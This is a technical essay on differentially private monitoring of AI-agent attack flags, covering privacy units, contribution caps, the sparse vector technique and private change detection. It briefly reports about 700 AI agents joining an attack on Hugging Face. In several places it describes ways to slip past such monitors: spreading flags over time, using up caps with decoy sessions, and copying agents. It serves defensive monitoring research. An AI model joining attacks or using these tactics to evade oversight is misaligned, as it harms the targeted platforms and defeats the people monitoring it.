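Some statistics that look as simple as a count are much harder to publish repeatedly. Suppose the classifier labels each flag with one or more types of attack, and every hour the monitor publishes the running total of the most common type. One flag changes this total by at most one, so a single release needs only about 1/ε of noise. Jain and colleagues proved that with many types and one new flag per step, publishing this total at every step raises the error to about T^(1/3) if the privacy guarantee allows a small δ, and to about √T if it doesn't.

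Publishing only the largest count at each step can still reveal every type's total, because the most common type can change. Suppose a long run of extra flags, all of one type, pushes that type into the lead. The published maximum then reveals that type's total, including the flags from before the run. The same happens for every type if each takes the lead in turn, so the mechanism needs enough noise to protect all the totals.

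A simple method that almost matches these limits is to recompute the answer every r steps and repeat it in between. The repeated answer can be out of date by up to r flags. With advanced composition, each of the T/r recomputations needs noise of about √(T/r)/ε. At ε = 1, the two errors are equal when r = T^(1/3), which means recomputing about every 20 hours in a run of 8,192 hours. Without a δ, the noise grows with T/r instead, so the two errors are equal when r = √T, or about every 90 hours.

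These rates leave out constants and logarithms, so they do not predict an error of 20 or 90 flags, but they show how error grows with the length of the run. Extending the run from 8,192 hours to ten years multiplies T^(1/3) by 2.2 and √T by 3.3, but log² T by only 1.6.

Allowing a percentage error avoids most of this loss of accuracy. Li, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Differentially Private Continual Release with Relative Error*, keep the last published answer until a private check shows that it is too far off. If the company accepts an error of about 10%, the largest total has to grow by roughly 10% between updates, so a total that reaches 8,192 needs only about 95 updates. The answers also have an additive error, which grows only with powers of log T and of the logarithm of the number of types.

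The method still works for the largest total when attackers react to what the monitor publishes. In that setting it fails to find the least common type, because an attacker can keep adding flags to whichever type the monitor reports as least common. The method requires totals that never fall, and it offers no clear gain for a plain running count, whose error already grows only with powers of log T.

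### Counting accounts when flags can be withdrawn

A company might want to publish how many distinct accounts are currently flagged. This total falls when human reviewers clear flags. If reviewers never cleared flags, each account would raise the total only once, and the tree could count first-time flags with an error that grows as a power of log T.

Withdrawals let a single flag affect every later total. Suppose an account counts as flagged whenever it has received more flags than withdrawals, and one account receives a flag and a withdrawal alternately. It enters the published number after each flag and leaves after each withdrawal. Without the first flag, its flags would never outnumber its withdrawals, and it would never appear in the number.

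In *Counting Distinct Elements in the Turnstile Model with Differential Privacy*, Jain, Kalemaj and colleagues (2023) use this example to explain why the tree no longer works well. They prove that the error must be at least about T^(1/4) when the guarantee protects a single flag or withdrawal, and at least about T^(1/3) when it protects an account's whole history. Waiting until the end of the run does not help here either.

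Recomputing at intervals achieves T^(1/3) error in both cases. For single events, this leaves a gap between T^(1/4) and T^(1/3), which *Skirting Additive Error Barriers for Private Turnstile Streams* (2026) describes as open.

The error can depend heavily on how the company records flags. If it can flag only unflagged accounts and clear only flagged ones, one event can no longer disrupt the whole later history, and the error for protecting single events drops back to powers of log T. Protecting an account's whole history still requires an error of about T^(1/3) in the worst case, because an account that switches status many times affects many totals.

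Most accounts probably switch status only a few times. The 2023 mechanism benefits from this because its error grows with √w, where w is the largest number of times any account switches. An account that switches w times changes at most w block counts at each level of the tree, so the Gaussian noise needs to grow only with √w. The value of w doesn't have to be set in advance, because the mechanism starts with a low estimate, privately checks how many accounts exceed it, and doubles it when too many do. Accounts over the current estimate drop out of the count, so the privacy guarantee still covers them.

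Memory can also be a problem, because an exact record of every account's status grows with the number of accounts. *Differentially Private Space-Efficient Algorithms for Counting Distinct Elements in the Turnstile Model* (2025) presents the first method whose memory grows more slowly than both the length of the stream and the number of possible accounts. Its error and memory use depend on how often any one account appears, so a few very active accounts can make the count less accurate.

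## Whose activity does the guarantee cover: one event, one person or one agent?

The counters described so far protect a single flag, but one customer's agents can raise many. A guarantee's privacy unit is what it protects, and a value of ε means little until the unit is known. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* describes mobility data that Google shared with researchers at an ε of 0.66. The unit was whether one user travelled between two particular areas, each about 1.3 square kilometres, in a particular week. The original paper did not state this clearly, so readers could have thought the 0.66 applied to everything a user did. The authors later published a clarification.

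### From one flag to a whole history

In 2010, Dwork and colleagues distinguished event-level privacy, which protects a single event, from user-level privacy, which hides all of one person's events, regardless of their number or timing. They considered event-level privacy sufficient for a website where people check flu symptoms, because most visitors would use it about once. A search engine is different because the same person may return thousands of times.

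Two other units lie between these extremes. User-day privacy, which several companies have chosen, protects everything one person does in a calendar day. *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams* (Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2014) proposed w-event privacy, which protects everything a person does within any w consecutive time steps. In the paper's example of a commuter's journey, event-level privacy hides each place the commuter passes, but not the route.

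Suppose each account can raise at most one flag an hour, and the company adds fresh Laplace noise to every hourly count. The table shows the noise needed for ε = 0.5 under each unit.

| Privacy unit | Hourly counts that one unit can change | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| One flag (event-level) | 1 | 2.8 |
| One account's day (user-day) | 24 | 68 |
| Any 168 hours of one account (w-event) | 168 | 475 |
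| One account's whole activity over 8,192 hours (user-level) | 8,192 | 23,200 |

All four rows could carry the label "ε = 0.5", but an account that raises a flag every hour has a total bound of 4,096 in the first row, 171 in the daily row, about 24 in the week-long row and 0.5 in the last.

### Two hundred flags from one account

Those totals come from the group privacy rule. If a mechanism protects one flag with ε, it protects any k flags together with kε, because removing each flag changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, and k removals multiply to a factor of at most e^(kε).

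At an event-level ε of 0.5, a reader who starts with a 50% suspicion about one flag can end with at most 62%. For ten flags from the same account, the limit is 99.3%. An account with 200 flagged sessions has almost no protection, because its combined bound is 100 and the odds can shift by a factor of e^100, a 44-digit number.

A guarantee with a δ fails sooner, because for k flags δ grows to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). At ε = 0.5, that sum exceeds 1 at 27 flags if δ starts at one in a million, and at 41 flags if it starts at one in a billion.

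An attacker can exploit this. At an event-level ε of 0.5, the noise on each hourly count has a standard deviation of 2.8, so 200 flags from one account in a single hour are easy to detect. If the account instead raises one flag an hour for 200 hours, the attacker can add up the 200 published counts. The account contributes 200 to that sum, and the noise in it has a standard deviation of 40. An attacker who knows all the other flags can then tell whether the account was active with more than 99% accuracy.

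### Protecting any stretch of time

A mechanism achieves w-event privacy by giving each release a share of the budget and keeping the total over any w consecutive steps to at most ε. With w = 1, this is event-level privacy. As w grows, it approaches user-level privacy, and on an endless stream the noise grows without limit.

A sliding 24-hour window is stricter than a calendar day. Suppose the company publishes one count late on Monday and another early on Tuesday, and each uses a full day's budget of 0.5. The user-day guarantee is still 0.5, but the two releases together use 1 within a single 24-hour window.

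The University of Salzburg's *Benchmarking w-event differential privacy mechanisms* describes the two simplest methods. "Uniform" uses a budget of ε/w at every step, which gives the noise of 475 in the table above. "Sample" uses the whole ε once every w steps and repeats the last answer in between. For a one-week window, this reduces the noise to 2.8, but the published count can be almost a week old.

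Kellaris and colleagues designed two methods that save budget when the counts change little. At each step, both methods privately compare the new count with the last published one. If the two are close, they repeat the old count and keep most of that step's budget for later. In one method, a new release absorbs the budget that earlier steps left unused. In the other, each new release gets a smaller share than the one before, until the budget used by earlier releases drops out of the window.

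Both methods suit a monitor whose count rarely changes, since they can use saved budget to report a sudden rise. An attack that changes the count every hour is harder to follow, especially with shrinking shares, because the numbers get noisier as the attack continues. The Salzburg project also warns that the field has no established way to compare w-event methods, so published rankings are hard to rely on.

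If an account is active in three separate weeks, a one-week window protects each week's activity, but the privacy losses from the three weeks add up. Some users may therefore want longer windows than others, and *Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (2026) allows each user to have a different requirement. A requirement can limit the privacy loss from recent releases or restrict future releases.

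### Tool calls, sessions, agents, accounts and organisations

Event-level privacy works best when each person causes few events, and AI agents make that unlikely. One customer can run thousands of agents, agents can start other agents, and a session can last for days and raise flags in many different hours. The company in the running example could choose any of these units:

| Unit | What the guarantee hides | What the company must be able to link |
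|---|---|---|
| Tool call | One action, such as reading a file or querying a database | Nothing |
| Session | Everything an agent does in one run | Tool calls to sessions, and sub-agents to the session that started them |
| Agent | All sessions of one agent | Sessions to a lasting identity for the agent |
| Account | Everything that all agents on the account do | Agents and sessions to accounts |
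| Organisation | Everything that all its accounts do | Accounts to their owner |

Protecting single tool calls is easy but achieves little, because an agent may retry a failed step dozens of times and each call can add to the privacy loss. A session corresponds better to one task, if it includes the work of sub-agents. If a session starts 50 sub-agents and the company treats each as a separate session, a bound of ε per session becomes 51ε for the whole task. Agents are also a poor unit, because a customer can copy one in seconds, and with 1,000 copies the customer's bound is 1,000ε.

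An account is the narrowest unit in the table whose guarantee does not weaken as a customer runs more agents. It doesn't fully cover a person with several accounts, because the privacy losses add up across accounts. A software firm might also serve thousands of its own users through one account, and the noise then has to hide the whole firm's activity.

Organisation-level privacy covers customers with many accounts, but the company must know which customer owns each account. An attacker can defeat this by registering under false names. An accurate count also cannot hide a very large customer that produces half the flags.

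Wider units therefore require the company to keep more identifying records in its unprotected raw log.

*Agents That Know Too Much*, a 2026 survey, covers a related case in which the agents themselves query private data. It lists a budget for a whole session as an open problem. A separate budget for each query does not limit the session's total. In one session, an agent can also retrieve documents, query a database, write to memory and message another agent. Each step may have its own protection, but no existing framework combines a differential privacy budget with access controls and the other protections into one guarantee. The survey also leaves open whether to enforce a privacy policy at the query, the tool call, the memory write, the action or the whole path. A budget for the full session would still not cover leaks between sessions, because an agent can store data in one session and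 reveal it to a different user in another.

### Capping what one account can add

User-level privacy requires a limit on how much one account can change the published numbers. A contribution cap sets this limit by counting only the first τ flags from each account, so removing an account changes at most τ of the counted flags. By group privacy, the company can then run any event-level counter at ε/τ and get a guarantee of ε for each account.

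Raising the cap leaves out fewer flags but requires more noise. Suppose 1,000 accounts raise flags during an 8,192-hour run. Of these, 900 raise one flag each, 80 raise five, 19 raise 20, and one raises 700, for a true total of 2,380. The table uses the improved tree with Laplace noise, whose standard deviation is 40 at ε = 1 without a cap. The overall error is the root-mean-square error from both the missing flags and the noise.

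| Cap per account | Flags counted | Flags missing | Standard deviation of the noise | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,380 | 40 | 1,381 |
| 5 | 1,400 | 980 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 880 | 400 | 967 |
| 20 | 1,700 | 680 | 800 | 1,050 |
| 700 | 2,380 | 0 | 28,000 | 28,000 |

The best of these caps, 10, still leaves out more than a third of the flags. Unlike noise, this bias always lowers the count, so averaging more releases does not remove it. *Continual Observation under User-level Differential Privacy* (Dong, Luo and Yi, 2023) gives an upper limit for the bias, which is the number of accounts above the cap times the gap between the busiest account's count and the cap. For a cap of 10, that is 20 × 690, or 13,800. The actual shortfall is only 880 because most of those 20 accounts are far less active than the busiest one.

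Counting only the first τ flags has another drawback in a long run. An account that reaches its cap in January adds nothing to the count for the rest of the year, even if it launches an attack in July. An attacker could use up the cap on purpose with harmless sessions that look suspicious. A fresh cap every day avoids this, but the guarantee then covers only one day of an account's activity, not its whole history.

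In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for the evaluation group METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. If all 700 agents had raised flags on one account, a monitor capped at five flags per account would have counted only five.

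A better counter would not solve this, because account-level privacy requires every output, including an alarm, to be almost as likely without the account as with it. If an alarm has a 1% chance of going off when an account is absent, then at an account-level ε of 0.5 it has at most a 1.65% chance when that account runs an attack, however many agents take part.

Attacks spread over many accounts are easier to detect because group privacy loosens the limit. For ten accounts, the factor is e^5, or about 148, which is large enough to allow a reliable alarm. A monitor with account-level privacy can therefore warn of a campaign across many customers, but it needs a large ε or a separate reporting channel to warn of a single operator with many agents.

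### Choosing the cap

The company cannot pick the best row of the table directly from the true number of flags per account, because those numbers are private. It could choose a cap using older public data or a rough guess, or spend part of the privacy budget on finding a suitable one.

Like Jain and colleagues' counter for flagged accounts, Dong and colleagues' method starts with a low limit, here 2, and doubles it when a private test finds that accounts have exceeded it. Each new test gets a smaller share of the budget, and the shares shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds the part set aside for testing, even on an endless stream.

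To keep noise from raising the cap, each test subtracts a safety margin from the number of accounts above the cap. By the method's formula, with ε = 1 and a 10% chance of failure, the margin for the first doubling is roughly 1,000 accounts after 8,192 steps, so the method needs a large population before it can adapt. In the example above, only 100 accounts raise more than two flags, so the cap would almost certainly stay at 2.

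With enough data, its error is roughly proportional to the number of events the busiest user has contributed so far, apart from logarithmic factors. No private method can have much lower error on both a dataset and the same dataset without its busiest user, because the method's outputs on the two must be hard to tell apart.

Dong and colleagues tested the adaptive method on 17.6 million AOL search records from about 470,000 users, the busiest of whom contributed 151,000. At ε = 2, the median error of the running count was 4.6%. The error was 162% with a fixed cap near the busiest user's total, and 96% with fresh noise added to every count under advanced composition. On Reddit posts, the adaptive method's error was 3.2%, compared with 1,140% for the fixed cap.

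The advantage was smaller on simulated data in which nobody contributed more than about 1,000 items. A fixed cap of 1,024 performed about as well on that data, but the researchers knew the contribution limit in advance, and a company with new kinds of agents may not.

Caps need more care when the monitor counts distinct things. Suppose it publishes the number of distinct attack techniques seen so far. One account uses ten techniques, and ten other accounts later use a different one of those techniques each. If the first account is removed, each of the other ten becomes the first to use its technique, so removing one account changes what eleven accounts contribute. Dong and colleagues solve this by applying the cap before identifying first appearances. One account can then change at most 2τ entries, so the counter runs at ε/(2τ).

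Discarding a busy user's extra data may not always be best. *Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Privacy* (2022) notes that, for averages, it is unclear whether discarding is best even when the data holder publishes only once.

### When one extra item shifts the rest

The usual definition of event-level privacy compares two streams that differ in one item at one time step. In some systems, however, adding one item also shifts later ones. For example, if reviewers check one flagged session per time step and the monitor publishes a running total of confirmed attacks, an extra session in the queue delays every later session by one step, until a step when the reviewers would otherwise have had nothing to check.

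Andersson, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation*, call two such streams edit-neighbouring. If confirmed and cleared cases alternate, one extra session can change the result at every later step. Each running total still changes by at most one, but the privacy argument for the tree fails because the change is no longer confined to one block of each size.

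They proved that the error of any counter whose noise does not depend on the data grows on these streams at least roughly as fast as T^(1/3), or √T when δ is zero. This bound applies to the tree and the square-root factorisation. They also built a counter whose error grows only with powers of log T, as in the standard setting, but with larger constants.

In an experiment with 10,000 steps, the chance of an event alternated between 10% and 90% every ten steps. An attacker who knew this pattern tried to tell whether someone had inserted an extra event at the start. To keep the attacker's success rate at 55% (guessing gives 50%), two standard counters needed about three and nine times as much error as the new counter. The pattern was artificial and made shifts easy to spot, but daily and weekly cycles in agent activity could give a real attacker a similar pattern to use.

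An hourly monitor avoids the problem if it counts every flag in the hour when it occurs, because an extra flag then changes only one count. But Andersson and colleagues point out that real systems have limited capacity. If the classifier or the reviewers fall behind, sessions wait in a queue and the shifts return.

Fixed-size batches have the same weakness. If the company publishes an update after every 50 sessions, one extra session moves the boundary of every later batch. Chan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy*, instead choose each batch size at random between U and 2U, so an extra event affects at most two neighbouring batches. Their guarantee hides whether an event took place, even from someone who sees exactly when each update appears. It also holds when people react to earlier releases, as attackers watching a monitor might.

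This protection delays updates. U grows with log(1/δ)/ε, so if the batching uses ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, U is about 28 times a constant not specified in the theorem. With a constant of 1, a batch would hold between 28 and 56 events. A busy service would fill a batch in seconds, but a monitor that receives ten serious flags a day would take about three to six days. The guarantee still covers only a single event, so an account that appears 200 times needs a cap here too.

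## How do the frequency of checks and the number of alerts affect accuracy?

A warning system raises alarms based on counts, and random noise can trigger an alarm when nothing unusual has happened. Frequent checks reveal attacks sooner, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. The loss of accuracy depends mainly on whether the company publishes every count or only the alarms.

The simplest design takes the noisy hourly counts that the company already publishes and raises an alert when one exceeds its usual level by a fixed margin. This is post-processing, so it uses no more of the privacy budget, however many thresholds readers try.

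### False alarms from noise alone

Laplace noise of scale 1/ε exceeds a margin m with probability ½e^(−εm). Over n checks, noise alone therefore causes (n/2)e^(−εm) false alarms on average. Setting that number to one gives

m = ln(n/2)/ε.

At an event-level ε of 1, limiting false alarms to one a year requires a margin of 5.2 flags for daily checks and 8.4 for hourly checks, so checking 24 times as often adds only about three flags. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3.

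The margin is far larger if the guarantee has to cover everything an account does. Suppose one account can add a flag to every count, and the year's total ε is 1. Each of the n counts then gets a budget of 1/n, so the margin becomes n ln(n/2). That is about 1,900 flags for daily checks and 73,000 for hourly checks. Gaussian noise with δ at one in a million lowers these margins to about 220 and 1,460, still large enough to hide most attacks.

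A threshold on a running total works the same way, but the tree's noise is larger, so the margin must be wider. A large error in one total is enough to cause a false alarm, so worst-case error suits this task. Bairaktari and colleagues call it a natural measure for monitoring.

### Ordinary fluctuation and detection delay

Flag counts vary even without privacy noise. If flags arise independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of an hourly count is the square root of its average. At 400 flags an hour that is 20, while event-level noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4. The combined standard deviation is 20.05, so the noise makes no practical difference. At 2 flags an hour, the natural variation and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1.4, and the combined standard deviation is 2.

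To keep false alarms to one a year at an average of 400 flags an hour, the company has to set its threshold about 76 flags above the average, with or without privacy noise. At an average of 2 flags an hour, the threshold is 10 flags without noise and about 12 with it. Real traffic has daily and weekly cycles, so the number of flags probably varies more than assumed here, which would make the noise matter even less.

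How long an attack goes unnoticed depends on how its flags are spread over time. Suppose an attack adds 20 flags an hour to the usual 400. An hourly check with a margin of 76 flags would take well over a week on average to catch it. A daily check has a margin of about 270 flags, and this attack adds 480 a day, so the check almost always catches it at the end of the first full day. If an attack adds 200 flags in a single hour and then stops, the hourly check catches it at once, but the daily check probably misses it.

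The company can run both checks on the same published hourly counts, because the noise in the sum of 24 counts is small compared with the daily total's natural fluctuation of 98.

For rare events, the interval matters more. Suppose the monitor counts confirmed attacks and the usual count is close to zero. A daily count with its own noise needs a margin of 5.2, but the sum of 24 noisy hourly counts needs about 20. The company could split its budget and publish hourly and daily counts separately, each at ε = 0.5. The margins would then be 16.8 for the hourly count and 10.4 for the daily one, so the company would detect sudden bursts more slowly but catch slow attacks more reliably.

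### Publishing only the alarms

The company can protect whole accounts with much less noise if it keeps the counts secret and publishes only whether each check raised an alert. The sparse vector technique does this as follows:

1. The company picks a threshold and adds one Laplace noise value of scale 2/ε to it. This noisy threshold stays secret.
2. Every hour, the program adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to the true count and compares the result with the noisy threshold.
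3. If the noisy count is lower, the program reports "no alert" and keeps the same noisy threshold for the next hour.
4. If the noisy count reaches the noisy threshold, the program reports an alert and stops.

To allow c alerts, the company runs the procedure up to c times, each with a budget of ε/c. The guarantee holds as long as an account can change each count by at most one, even if it does so in every hour of the year.

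Silent checks add nothing to the privacy loss because they all depend on the same noisy threshold. Suppose the program stays silent for 999 hours and then raises an alert. All 999 hours are silent only if the highest noisy count among them is below the noisy threshold. Removing one account lowers that count by at most one, and lowering the threshold noise by the same amount would keep every silent hour silent. Because the threshold noise has a scale of 2/ε, a shift of one changes its likelihood by a factor of at most e^(ε/2).

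The alert must also still occur in the same hour. The threshold may have moved by one and the count in that hour by one in the opposite direction, so the noise in that hour has to shift by up to two. At a scale of 4/ε, this shift contributes another factor of e^(ε/2), for a total of e^ε. The total does not depend on the number of silent hours and would be the same with 999,000 of them.

More checks do make errors more likely, because the largest of many noise values tends to be larger. The standard accuracy bound, which Li and colleagues restate, covers k checks and one alert. Except with probability β, the program raises no alert at a count more than α below the threshold and misses no count more than α above it, where

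α = 8(ln k + ln(2/β))/ε.

For 8,760 hourly checks at ε = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, α is about 102. With ten alerts, each run has a tenth of the budget and of the allowed failure probability, which raises α to about 1,200. The table gives α for other combinations over one year.

| Checks | One alert | Ten alerts | One hundred alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 77 | 950 | 11,400 |
| Hourly | 102 | 1,200 | 13,900 |
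| Every minute | 135 | 1,530 | 17,200 |

Going from daily checks to checks every minute raises the bound by at most three quarters, while going from one alert to ten raises it about twelvefold. Under this technique, a company can check as often as it likes but has to limit how many alerts it gets.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

The bound of 102 meets a stricter standard than the earlier margins of 8.4 and 73,000. Those margins allow an average of one false alarm a year and don't account for missed attacks, whereas the bound limits the chance of any false alarm or missed attack during the year to 5%. The bound is also conservative, because its proof adds the worst cases for the threshold noise and the count noise separately.

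A fairer comparison holds every method to a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year of hourly checks and a 95% chance of catching a sudden one-hour jump. The table shows the smallest jump for which each method meets both targets at ε = 1 when the usual count is steady.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Smallest jump caught |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on published counts, Laplace noise | One flag | 14 |
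| Threshold on published counts, Laplace noise | One account, up to one flag an hour | 120,000 |
| Threshold on published counts, Gaussian noise, δ = 10⁻⁶ | One account, up to one flag an hour | 2,400 |
| Sparse vector technique, one alert | One account, up to one flag an hour | 57 |

A margin of 57 is small for a busy monitor. If 400 different accounts raise a flag in a typical hour, natural fluctuation alone requires a margin of about 76, so protecting whole accounts reduces accuracy only slightly. But the company's privacy budget allows only one alert and no counts.

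The technique also works with statistics that are hard to publish continuously. For example, every minute the program could check how many distinct accounts have raised a flag in the past 24 hours. One account changes that number by at most one, even if its agents raise thousands of flags. The limit from the previous section still applies, so such a monitor can detect a campaign across many accounts but not a large attack from a single account.

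A long attack could quickly use up all the alerts. If the count stays high for ten hours and the program restarts after every alert, the program may use ten alerts on one attack. The company can avoid this by pausing the checks for a day after an alert, or by raising the threshold until people have investigated. Neither rule causes extra privacy loss, because both depend only on published alerts, and the guarantee lets the company choose each new check based on earlier results. False alarms also use up alerts, and an attacker could trigger them on purpose.

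### Versions that were not private

Small changes to the sparse vector technique can break its privacy guarantee. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) compares six versions, five from earlier publications and one new. Only the new version and the one in Dwork and Roth's textbook gave the promised protection.

Two of the flawed versions never stopped, however many alerts they raised. One of these also added noise to the threshold but not to the counts. If that version raises no alert at two o'clock but raises one at three, the count at three must be higher, because both hours use the same threshold. If removing one person's data would reverse that order, this output can occur only when that person's data is included, which no finite ε allows.

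Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015), in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, had already concluded that threshold tests without a limit on alerts are not differentially private for any finite ε. Lyu and colleagues agreed with this conclusion for the versions they studied but found a subtle error in the proof. They noticed the error because the same argument would have shown that their own version, which they had proved private, was not private.

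Another version, from lecture notes that Roth wrote in 2011, published the noisy count behind each alert. This reveals information about the noisy threshold, which must lie below any count that triggered an alert. The threshold noise has to stay secret for checks without alerts to use no budget. If readers need to know how far the count rose, the monitor can set aside a further part of the budget, ε₃, add fresh Laplace noise of scale c/ε₃ to the true count, and publish the result.

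The remaining flawed version limited the number of alerts but did not increase the noise as that limit rose. Its developers used it to find the 50 to 400 most common combinations of items in a dataset. By Lyu and colleagues' formula for this use, a stated ε of 1 was really about 38 with a limit of 50 alerts and 300 with a limit of 400. A correct version would have given much less accurate results, so Lyu and colleagues consider the published comparisons invalid.

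Software can now catch such mistakes. *Testing Differential Privacy with Dual Interpreters* (2020) describes an automated tester that rejects all four flawed versions and accepts the two correct ones. A company that writes its own alert program could run a similar test before using the program, although passing is weaker evidence than a proof.

### Less noise for the same guarantee

Lyu and colleagues also reduced the noise in the correct version. The textbook procedure draws a new noisy threshold after every alert, so the threshold noise has to grow with the number of alerts. They proved that the program can keep one noisy threshold throughout, in which case only the noise on the counts has to grow.

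The monitor can reduce the noise further when it checks plain flag counts. Removing an account lowers each count or leaves it unchanged, so the threshold and the count in the alert hour never have to move in opposite directions. The noise added to that hour's count then has to shift by at most one instead of two, so half the noise scale is enough. This would not hold if the monitor checked the difference between this week's count and last week's, because removing an account could raise some differences and lower others.

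The budget can also be split unevenly between the threshold and the counts. For plain counts, the best ratio is 1 to c^(2/3), which gives the counts a larger share when there are many alerts. With ten alerts at ε = 1, all three changes together cut the standard deviation of the noise in each comparison from 63 to 19. The smallest jump that a year of hourly checks can reliably catch, by the same targets as before, falls from about 570 to 170. With one alert, it falls from 57 to 31.

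*Unleash the Power of Ellipsis* (2024) replaces the Laplace noise on the counts with exponential noise, which varies less at the same privacy level. Exponential noise is never negative, so it pushes every comparison upwards, and the method corrects the threshold to compensate.

When all the data are already available, the exponential mechanism is a better choice than the sparse vector technique. To find the worst hour of last year, it picks an hour at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with the hour's count. For 8,760 hours at ε = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, Lyu and colleagues' formula gives an error margin of about 12 for the exponential mechanism, against 102 for the sparse vector technique. Their experiments also favoured the exponential mechanism. A live monitor cannot use it this way because it has to decide on each hour before the next hour's data arrive.

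### Detecting a lasting change

Checking each hour separately is slow to detect a small but lasting increase. Suppose the usual rate doubles from 2 flags an hour to 4. With the threshold of about 12 that event-level noise requires, the alarm would take roughly two weeks to go off.

Change-point detection adds up evidence over time instead. The standard method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running score. Each hour, it adds the logarithm of how many times more likely the new count is at the higher rate than at the usual one, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. For a change from 2 to 4 flags an hour, an hour with x flags adds about 0.69x − 2, so 2 flags lower the score by 0.61 and 4 flags raise it by 0.77. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold b.

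To keep false alarms to an average of at most one every γ hours, the alarm threshold b has to be about ln γ. For one false alarm a year (γ = 8,760), b is about 9.1. After the change, the score rises by an average of 0.77 an hour, so it reaches this threshold and triggers the alarm after about 12 hours.

The company could run CUSUM on its published noisy counts without any further privacy loss. If it publishes only the alarm, it can add noise to the score instead of the counts. *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) combines CUSUM with the sparse vector technique. The resulting method, DP-CUSUM, adds Laplace noise of scale 2Δ/ε to the threshold once and new noise of the same scale to each hour's score, where Δ is the most that one protected observation can change the score. This is less noise than the textbook version of the sparse vector technique adds,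 but it is enough because, as with plain counts, changing one observation moves all later scores in the same direction.

They proved that for very long times between false alarms, the delay is at most about

ln γ / (h·I), where h is the smaller of 1 and ε/(2Δ),

and I is the average hourly rise in the score after the change. If ε is at least 2Δ, privacy does not affect the leading term of the delay. In the example, one flag changes the score by 0.69, so ε would have to be about 1.4 or more. At ε = 1 the formula gives 16 hours instead of 12, and at ε = 0.1 about a week.

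These figures are optimistic for a single year because the formula ignores terms that become negligible only over very long runs. Xie and Zhang's bound requires a threshold of 26.5 to guarantee at most one false alarm a year at ε = 1. The score takes about 34 hours to reach that threshold, and the noise may add to the delay. A company would do better to set the threshold by simulation. Nobody knows whether another private method could be faster when ε is below 2Δ.

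This protection covers one observation, such as a flag. An account that raises a flag every hour adds 0.69 to the score every hour, and CUSUM is designed to accumulate these contributions. DP-CUSUM therefore cannot protect a whole account for a year with the same noise and privacy budget it uses to protect one observation, although the sparse vector technique can when it checks separate hourly counts.

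### What the experiments found

Private change-point detection began with *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection* (Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues, 2018). Its online method analyzes a sliding window of recent observations. It uses half the privacy budget to decide whether the window contains a change and the other half to estimate when it happened.

In simulations with 200 observations and a change at the hundredth, the program located the change well even at fairly small ε. It also worked when the real change was larger than the one it was set to detect, which is encouraging because the size of the next attack can't be known in advance. The proven guarantees are much weaker. For a change from 20% to 80% in the share of positive observations, the theorem allows an error of up to 538 observations, with a 5% chance of failure, which is more than the 200 observations in the dataset.

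Deciding when to raise the alarm was harder. The online simulations placed the change at observation 5,000 and used only the larger changes. A window of 200 was too short, so the researchers used 700. For bell-curve data, even 700 was too short to keep false alarms within the target, and the false alarm rate was high at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. Once the method found the right window, it located the change about as accurately as it did with the full data.

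Xie and Zhang compared DP-CUSUM with the older method over 10,000 simulated runs per setting. DP-CUSUM detected changes with much shorter delays, especially when false alarms had to be rare. The comparison somewhat favours DP-CUSUM because it reports only that a change has happened, while the older method spends half its privacy budget on estimating when. Both methods were also given the distributions before and after the change, which a company facing a new kind of attack would not have.

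When a single observation can change the score by any amount, Xie and Zhang use a weaker privacy guarantee with a δ. It averages over the random value of the protected observation, whereas ordinary differential privacy holds for every possible value. Their simulations set δ to 0.1, which is far too high for a real release. In their example of a small shift in a bell curve, privacy stops affecting the leading term of the delay once ε reaches about 0.8. With δ at one in a million, that threshold would rise to about 2.

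A monitor may need to follow several streams, such as different types of attack or different providers. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, keep one CUSUM score per stream and add noise to the sum. Each observation belongs to only one stream, so the noise does not grow with the number of streams. An attack too weak to notice in any single stream can still raise the sum. However, the alarm does not identify the affected streams, and random variation in many unaffected streams can hide a change in a few.

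They tested the method on traffic from nine household devices, including doorbells, thermostats and cameras, that attackers had added to a botnet. At ε = 1, the noisy score crossed the threshold shortly after the attack began. This traffic is closer to the running example than simulated data would be, but the paper shows only a single run. The program had also learned to recognize the attack from earlier ones of the same kind.

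Detection takes much longer in the local model. *Locally private online change point detection* (2021) studied changes in the relationship between variables and found that, ignoring constants, privacy multiplies the delay by at least 1/ε² for ε up to 1, which is a factor of 100 at ε = 0.1. *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection* (2026) proves a related limit on how accurately any method can locate a change. For small ε, the rate at which errors become rarer with more data falls to about ε²/4 of its value without privacy, so a method would need roughly 400 times as much data at ε = 0.1. By comparison, the leading term of DP-CUSUM's delay grows only with 1/ε.

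### How small an attack can any private monitor catch?

The argument behind the 2010 bound on running totals also limits any alarm whose privacy guarantee has no δ. Suppose a monitor checks hourly for a year at an event-level ε of 1 and has at most a 5% chance of raising an alert if nothing happens. That 5% is spread over 8,760 checks, so in at least one hour the chance of raising the first alert is at most 1 in 175,200. Adding k flags in that hour can multiply this chance by at most e^k, so raising it to 95% takes at least 13 flags.

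For event-level protection, a simple threshold on published noisy counts catches a jump of 14, which is close to the limit of 13, so a better method could improve on it only slightly. The same limit applies to account-level protection if the extra flags come from different accounts. For account-level protection, the sparse vector technique with the reduced noise needs a jump of 31, so a better method might still catch attacks less than half that size.

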